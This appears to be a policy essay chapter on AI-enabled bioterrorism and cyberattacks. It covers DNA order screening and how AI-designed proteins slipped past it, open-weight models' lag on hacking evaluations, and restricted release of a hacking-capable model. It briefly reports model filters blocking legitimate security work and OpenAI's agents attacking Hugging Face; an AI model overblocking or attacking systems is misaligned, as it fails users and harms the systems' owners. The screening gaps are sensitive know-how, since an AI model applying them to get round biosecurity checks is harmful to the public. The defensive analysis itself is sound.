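Nobody can recall a released pathogen, so controls on biological attacks have to work before the release. These attacks are harder to prepare in private than a deepfake because someone must make the physical material, though an AI model may help with the design and instructions. Most such projects would need custom-made DNA, and the companies that sell it can check each order, whichever AI model the customer used and whether or not its developer filtered biology out of the training data.

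### How suppliers check an order

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, whose sequence carries genetic instructions. Biologists order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it to them. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

DNA synthesis has become very cheap. Microbiologists spent $300,000 to build the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, and the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote the paper for IFP, a Washington think tank.

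A supplier that screens its orders works roughly like this:

1. An order arrives with the sequence and the customer's details.
2. The supplier checks that the customer is a real researcher, using publications, employers and sanctions lists.
3. Software compares the sequence with a list of *sequences of concern*, which come from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
4. If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order and may ask what it is for. The supplier then ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the police.

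A person needs to review each match because vaccine researchers order DNA from many of the same viruses that an attacker might want, so a match alone doesn't show that the customer is an attacker.

Comparing sequences costs very little. Checking customers costs more, but AI has made it cheaper. In a study that IFP cites, a check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so AI assistance cuts the cost of checking a new customer from 7–20% of one order to less than 2%.

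### Microsoft's test with AI-designed proteins

Screening orders against a list works well when a dangerous sequence resembles something on it. Many genes carry instructions for proteins, and AI design software can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that may still work like a known one. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether suppliers' software would recognise such variants. Microsoft researchers led the study.

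Researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four systems that screen DNA orders, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands passed undetected. The team then worked with the software's makers to repair it. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the repaired systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

The 97% is a share of the variants in one test, so it doesn't measure the chance of catching an attacker. The test ran entirely on computers, and many of the missed variants might not work as real proteins. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. But an attacker would need only one working variant, and design software is improving.

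The team did not publish the sensitive data and code. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them, and researchers who want access must apply and explain who they are and why they need it. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check. But the Kia and Hyundai thefts showed how much damage a published method can do, and the makers of the screening software, who most needed the details, already had them.

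*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), a follow-up study, reports tests in which researchers cut AI-designed variants into short pieces. Two of the four repaired systems reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The study still calls for new methods, because AI design will keep improving.

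*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, goes further and predicts that screening against lists will eventually fail. One alternative is software that predicts what a sequence would do, even if it matches nothing known. Another is a watermark, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that marks AI-designed proteins without damaging their function. A watermark could reassure a supplier about an honest customer's design, but it would not help detect designs from software that doesn't add one.

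### What the law requires

Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s. In late 2026 the rules differed a good deal from place to place.

| Place | Share of gene-length suppliers | Rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Federal policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
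| European Union | 11% | None yet; the proposed Biotech Act would require screening | Nobody |
| Britain | Not given | Government guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |

A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but it let suppliers certify their own screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software and maintain the list of sequences to screen for. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

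Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that it may not receive. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the duty to screen orders to every supplier. The House bill was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers have a reason to support one, since careful firms now compete with rivals that skip the checks.

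Euronews (2026) reported in June that no European law governed DNA orders. By August, British ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of suppliers that screen orders. The main voluntary group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had 40 members in 2025 (Diggans 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, so the members would make up at most a fifth. Their share of orders is probably higher, because several are large. Some suppliers outside the group also screen.

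### Suppliers that do not screen

The obvious form of displacement is for a buyer to switch to a supplier that does not check orders. In a test purchase for the IFP guide, one such supplier delivered a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome to a shared office. The fragment is harmless by itself, but the purchase shows how little some suppliers check. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers cannot measure displacement as they did with car theft. They rely on test purchases and models instead.

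IFP argues that screening can work well even if some suppliers don't do it, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. Similarly, if a buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen, every order carries some risk of a police investigation.

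A simple version of this reasoning shows what it depends on. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order, and *r* the chance that a buyer who is caught stops trying, because of arrest or discouragement. If the buyer picks suppliers at random and keeps trying until one of these things happens, the chance of getting the DNA is

s = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

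The table assumes that screening suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if half of those caught stop | Buyer succeeds if 90% of those caught stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 18% | 11% |

Each increase in coverage helps more than the last. Reporting an order is as important as refusing it, because in every row of the table a buyer who can keep trying without consequences will eventually succeed. In IFP's own, more detailed model, screening also has little benefit until more than half of suppliers do it, and IFP recommends a target of 80%.

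The table's weak point is its assumption that buyers choose suppliers at random. A buyer who knows of one supplier that doesn't screen will succeed in every row except the last. A car thief cannot see a hidden transmitter, but a customer may be able to find out whether a company screens its orders. The American policy may make this easier, since researchers need to know which suppliers have been certified. IFP warns that publishing lists of certified suppliers would show attackers which companies to avoid. A law that covered every supplier in a country would largely remove this problem.

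Suppliers are spread across countries, which limits what any one government can achieve. The United States and the European Union together have 36% of gene-length suppliers. Adding China, which has 33%, would bring the total to only 69%. The number of suppliers matters more here than their market share, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

National rules can still improve screening abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers elsewhere may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

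RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared three kinds of rule. It estimated annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition on research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law covering everyone. The American policy is a funding condition, which in this model has about a quarter of the net benefit of a general law. The amounts depend on guesses about very rare disasters, so they are less believable than the ranking of the three options. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for mandatory screening, helped pay for the research.

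### Benchtop machines, split orders and live samples

A laboratory can also make short pieces of DNA itself, on a machine about the size of a small refrigerator. The new American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. But it doesn't cover machines already in use, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Manufacturers may offer to buy old machines back, but they don't have to.

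This resembles the Dutch immobiliser rule, which also began with new products. Few laboratories own a benchtop machine so far, so acting now would leave few unprotected ones in use. IFP found nobody working full-time on the problem. If the machines become able to make gene-length DNA before the safeguards are common, the chokepoint could disappear.

Someone might also **split an order** among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. Better software at each company can help only so far, because a short piece contains less information. It would help more if suppliers sent their orders to a common clearing house, which could compare them and detect when separate purchases belonged together. Early work on one has begun. It would need many members, including makers of short DNA, which may outnumber suppliers of whole genes five to one. It would also have to keep customers' designs secret,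 or honest customers would avoid the suppliers that took part.

Someone who already has a **live pathogen** can modify it without ordering a synthetic genome, which IFP describes as far easier than building one. Gronvall likewise objects that the American policy leaves open other ways to alter DNA. Screening would therefore shift some of the danger to laboratories and collections that hold samples. These also have guardians, and a stranger who asks for a live sample should attract more attention than one who orders DNA online. Shipments of samples and firms that do laboratory work for hire need their own checks.

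### Does the check keep its value as AI gets cheaper?

The case for controlling a physical step, whatever happens to AI, rests on four premises:

1. A biological weapon is a physical thing, so a design alone harms nobody.
2. Nearly every way to engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic needs synthetic DNA.
3. Few companies can make long, accurate DNA, and an attacker cannot easily replace them.
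4. Those companies can recognise a dangerous order.

If all four conditions still hold as capable AI models get cheaper, screening will stop about the same share of attempts, even if the models become free. It would also apply to people using stolen or open-weight models, whom no AI company can monitor.

A weapon must be physical, and the claim about synthetic DNA is mostly sound for engineered pathogens but does not cover natural ones. IFP and its partners compared DNA orders with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. Pipettes are common and have many innocent uses, whereas a DNA order shows both who is buying and what they want. But the methamphetamine controls showed that a chokepoint lasts only until producers find a substitute.

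AI most threatens the last two premises. People can use it to disguise a dangerous design, and it may help them develop better benchtop machines. It could also guide a novice through a harder route that avoids the supplier. One trial followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Access to models from mid-2025 did not substantially improve their performance on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the overall result is little reassurance now.

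The screening software belongs to the DNA suppliers, so they can repair it, as Wittmann's team did, and an attacker cannot decline the update. Defenders lack this advantage with open-weight models. Suppliers can therefore keep improving their detection of disguised orders. The more serious objection is that attackers may avoid suppliers altogether, since better screening software only helps when an order is placed.

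As with the rare catastrophes discussed earlier, danger can increase even while a control keeps working, if cheap AI multiplies the number of people trying. In the table's 80% row, 44 of every 100 buyers get the DNA if half of those caught give up. They would still have to assemble it and produce a working virus, and many would fail. Screening therefore needs to cover nearly every supplier well before AI makes those steps easy.

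Many harms from AI involve no step comparable to ordering DNA, where a supplier can screen the request. A person can make a sexual deepfake or a propaganda campaign entirely on a computer and distribute it over ordinary networks. Fraud comes closer, because the money has to reach an account that a bank can freeze. A cyberattack may need only a flaw in the target's software, with no purchase or delivery. The defender then has to find and repair the flaw before the attacker uses it.

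## A head start for cyber defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to repair their own software before attackers had the same tools. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company kept it from the public, but it expected competitors to have similar models before long. The plan was an attempt to use the critical period that Pilz and colleagues had described in theory.

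### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

About 50 organisations got access at the start. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These organisations had one to nine weeks of access before the public got Fable 5, whose filters limited its use for hacking.

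Their lead over people using other companies' models was shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in British government tests that spring, scoring 71% on expert-level hacking puzzles to Mythos Preview's 69%, gentic.news reported.

The organisations found flaws very quickly, with more than 10,000 that Anthropic classed as high or critical in severity by 22 May (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The fixes are good for Firefox users, but such a large increase between models suggests that the next model may find many flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

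Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the organisations had repaired in total, but it did give figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
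| Repaired | 75 |

The model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. That share was bound to be low so early, and Anthropic thinks the count leaves out some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

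Companies that fix their own code can work faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used a weaker public model to repair over 2,100 flaws.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The head start ends when somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, estimated how long open-weight models had been taking to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

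Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which included finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight would normally require someone with over ten years' experience. Each model also had ten attempts at attacking The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

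| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably over 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. The summary leaves out V4-Pro's poor result on the network, but this matters little for security because an attacker can choose whichever open model is best.

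The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, which helps if a single success is enough. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so an attacker's real costs may differ.

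AISI did not specially adapt the open models to the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the simulated network had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the network results as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

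The comparison models date from February 2026 or earlier. Some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI has seen came that April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match those two.

### Kimi K3 and the harder network

A partial answer came later in July from tests of Kimi K3 that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran shortly before Moonshot AI published the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The American models ran without their usual safeguards. Some of the figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

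| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, succeeded in three of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to show a clear difference between the models. By that measure, an open-weight model repeated Mythos Preview's success less than four months after its release. ExploitBench suggests a much longer lag, because Kimi K3 never gained the full control that the leading models gained about half the time. The two institutes did not convert their results into a lag in months.

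The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the uneven results. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would teach coding but little about attacks. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models lengthen the head start even when they cannot stop distillation. But Fable 5 was available for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 was released, so Moonshot had little time to copy that model.

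Meanwhile, the closed models kept improving. AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

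The models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some help. Even so, only eight months had passed since a model first completed the much easier network. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, one as capable as these should appear by about July 2027. It could appear sooner because OpenAI had built both models before the test.

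### Is the head start long enough?

That depends on how quickly organisations install repairs. Suppose half of them install a repair within *h* months, half of the rest in the next *h* months, and so on. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

share exposed = 2^(−t/h)

The columns show the bottom and top of AISI's recent estimate, and the top of its 2025 range.

| Time for half to install the repair | Exposed after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
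|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

The shrinking head start matters most for organisations in the middle, because well-run ones can cope with even the shortest of the three head starts and slow ones would struggle with even the longest. At the three-month pace, cutting the head start from ten months to four leaves four times as many organisations exposed.

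The table counts time from when a repair becomes available, but somebody first has to find the flaw, check it and write the repair. If that takes six weeks, a four-month head start leaves two and a half months for installation. At the three-month pace, 56% of organisations would then still be exposed. Researchers by convention wait about 45 days after a repair comes out before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to install it, but some users will need much longer.

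Software makers are fixing flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month. Every organisation that uses the software then has more updates to test and install, so its backlog can grow.

### What fast repairs cost

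An update can also break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026, several large organisations had technical failures within a week, and some people blamed the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The table shows the causes that the organisations and officials gave, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

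| Organisation | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11 November | Defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | Malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Failure of its own system |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | Unspecified technical issue |
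| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Repair of security flaws in PHP |

Only the NSA's outage has been publicly linked to security repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not restart properly after the repairs. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, Matishak (2026) reports that a source confirmed this. The agency closed its headquarters to most staff that evening. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, but it was not known at that point whether AI had found the flaw being repaired. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, and the government found no sign that an attack had caused any of the outages or that they were connected.

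One case in seven is weak evidence of a general problem, but there is a real trade-off between repairing flaws quickly and keeping systems running. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials warn that pressure to make quick repairs can increase downtime.

Suppose that an organisation has a 2% chance of a $1 million outage if it installs an update without testing it, an expected cost of $20,000. Testing the update for two weeks avoids the outage but leaves a 0.5% chance of a $2 million break-in, an expected cost of $10,000, so waiting is better. If cheap AI raises the chance of a break-in to 3%, the expected cost of waiting rises to $60,000 and the organisation should install the update at once. It would then be reasonable to accept some extra outages in return for better security, though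 not at a hospital that cannot safely go offline for a day.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* made the general case for this strategy a year before Mythos Preview. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She agrees with them that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she disagrees that controlling access can solve the problem for more than a couple of years.

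Her argument starts from the falling cost of AI development. A government can keep watching the few developers of the most advanced models, but it must control more people every year if it wants to stop anyone from having a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

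Toner therefore proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period for building defences against it. In cybersecurity, governments could train the operators of power grids and hospitals, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that work on defences starts sooner.

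Toner disagrees with supporters of access controls less than it first appears. She favors keeping new models private for a while, and notes that many people who call for non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two. She objects to policies that depend on keeping an ability scarce forever. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

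Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to have many defences besides well-behaved models and limits on access. They call *resilience* the most neglected of these defences and think it must become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt.

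A buffer is useful when someone can predict which danger is coming, but many resilience measures help even when nobody can. A hospital with an offline backup can restore its records after an attack, even if nobody predicted the method, and after a fire or a faulty update. Governments can justify spending on such measures without agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this limits how quickly AI will transform society. This is reassuring about some effects of AI, but it is a problem for their own remedy, because repairing software, training staff and replacing old equipment all require organisations to change. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may have to find money, hire a contractor and schedule a shutdown before it can update its systems.

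Poor incentives also weaken resilience. A company that delays an update avoids the risk that the update will cause an outage, but its customers may suffer most if attackers break in. Volunteers who maintain open-source code protect millions of people, often without pay. More warning alone will not change these incentives, but governments could pay for the maintenance or make companies liable for neglecting known flaws.

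### Systems that nobody repairs

Some systems will stay vulnerable however long the head start lasts. A factory may depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, and many owners ignore updates, as Kia and Hyundai found after the method for stealing their cars became public. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

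Attackers are already using old weaknesses. In November 2026 the centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, often with cheap open-weight models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A simple explanation is that attackers didn't need new flaws while so many old ones remained, though defenders may instead have repaired the new ones in time.

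Owners of old systems can still make them harder to attack by disconnecting them from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, or separating them from the rest of the network. These measures don't depend on anyone finding and repairing a particular flaw, so they also help against flaws that only a future model will discover.

### Attackers have the same months

Criminals and hostile states also use the interval. They can practise with weaker models, steal passwords that will still work later, and prepare tools for a better model to use. Repairs can help them too, because an attacker can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this (Grantham-Philips and colleagues). Once a repair is released, users may have days rather than months to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

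Attackers can also experiment more freely. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warns that if an attacker's AI agent crashes a stranger's server, the attacker tries elsewhere, but a defender who lets an agent change a live banking system could stop customers from paying their bills (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Restricting access can also keep out defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. The rest could use public models, whose filters sometimes block legitimate security work. Anthropic applies fewer filters to vetted professionals. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

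These objections are reasons to value the interval less, but not reasons to give everyone the model at once. The 50 original partners make software that billions of people use. When they repair a flaw before attackers find it, the update can protect a small company that has never heard of Mythos Preview, provided the company installs it.

### Harms without a software repair

Cybersecurity suits this strategy unusually well because one software fix can quickly reach millions of computers. Biology has no defence that spreads as fast. Even if a model helped design a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people would still take time.

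Toner's suggestions for biology therefore include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and screening DNA orders, all of which take time to set up. A few months' notice might be enough to hand out masks from an existing stockpile, but probably not to build factories to make more. She judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The American policy on DNA screening will not take full effect until more than two years after that warning.
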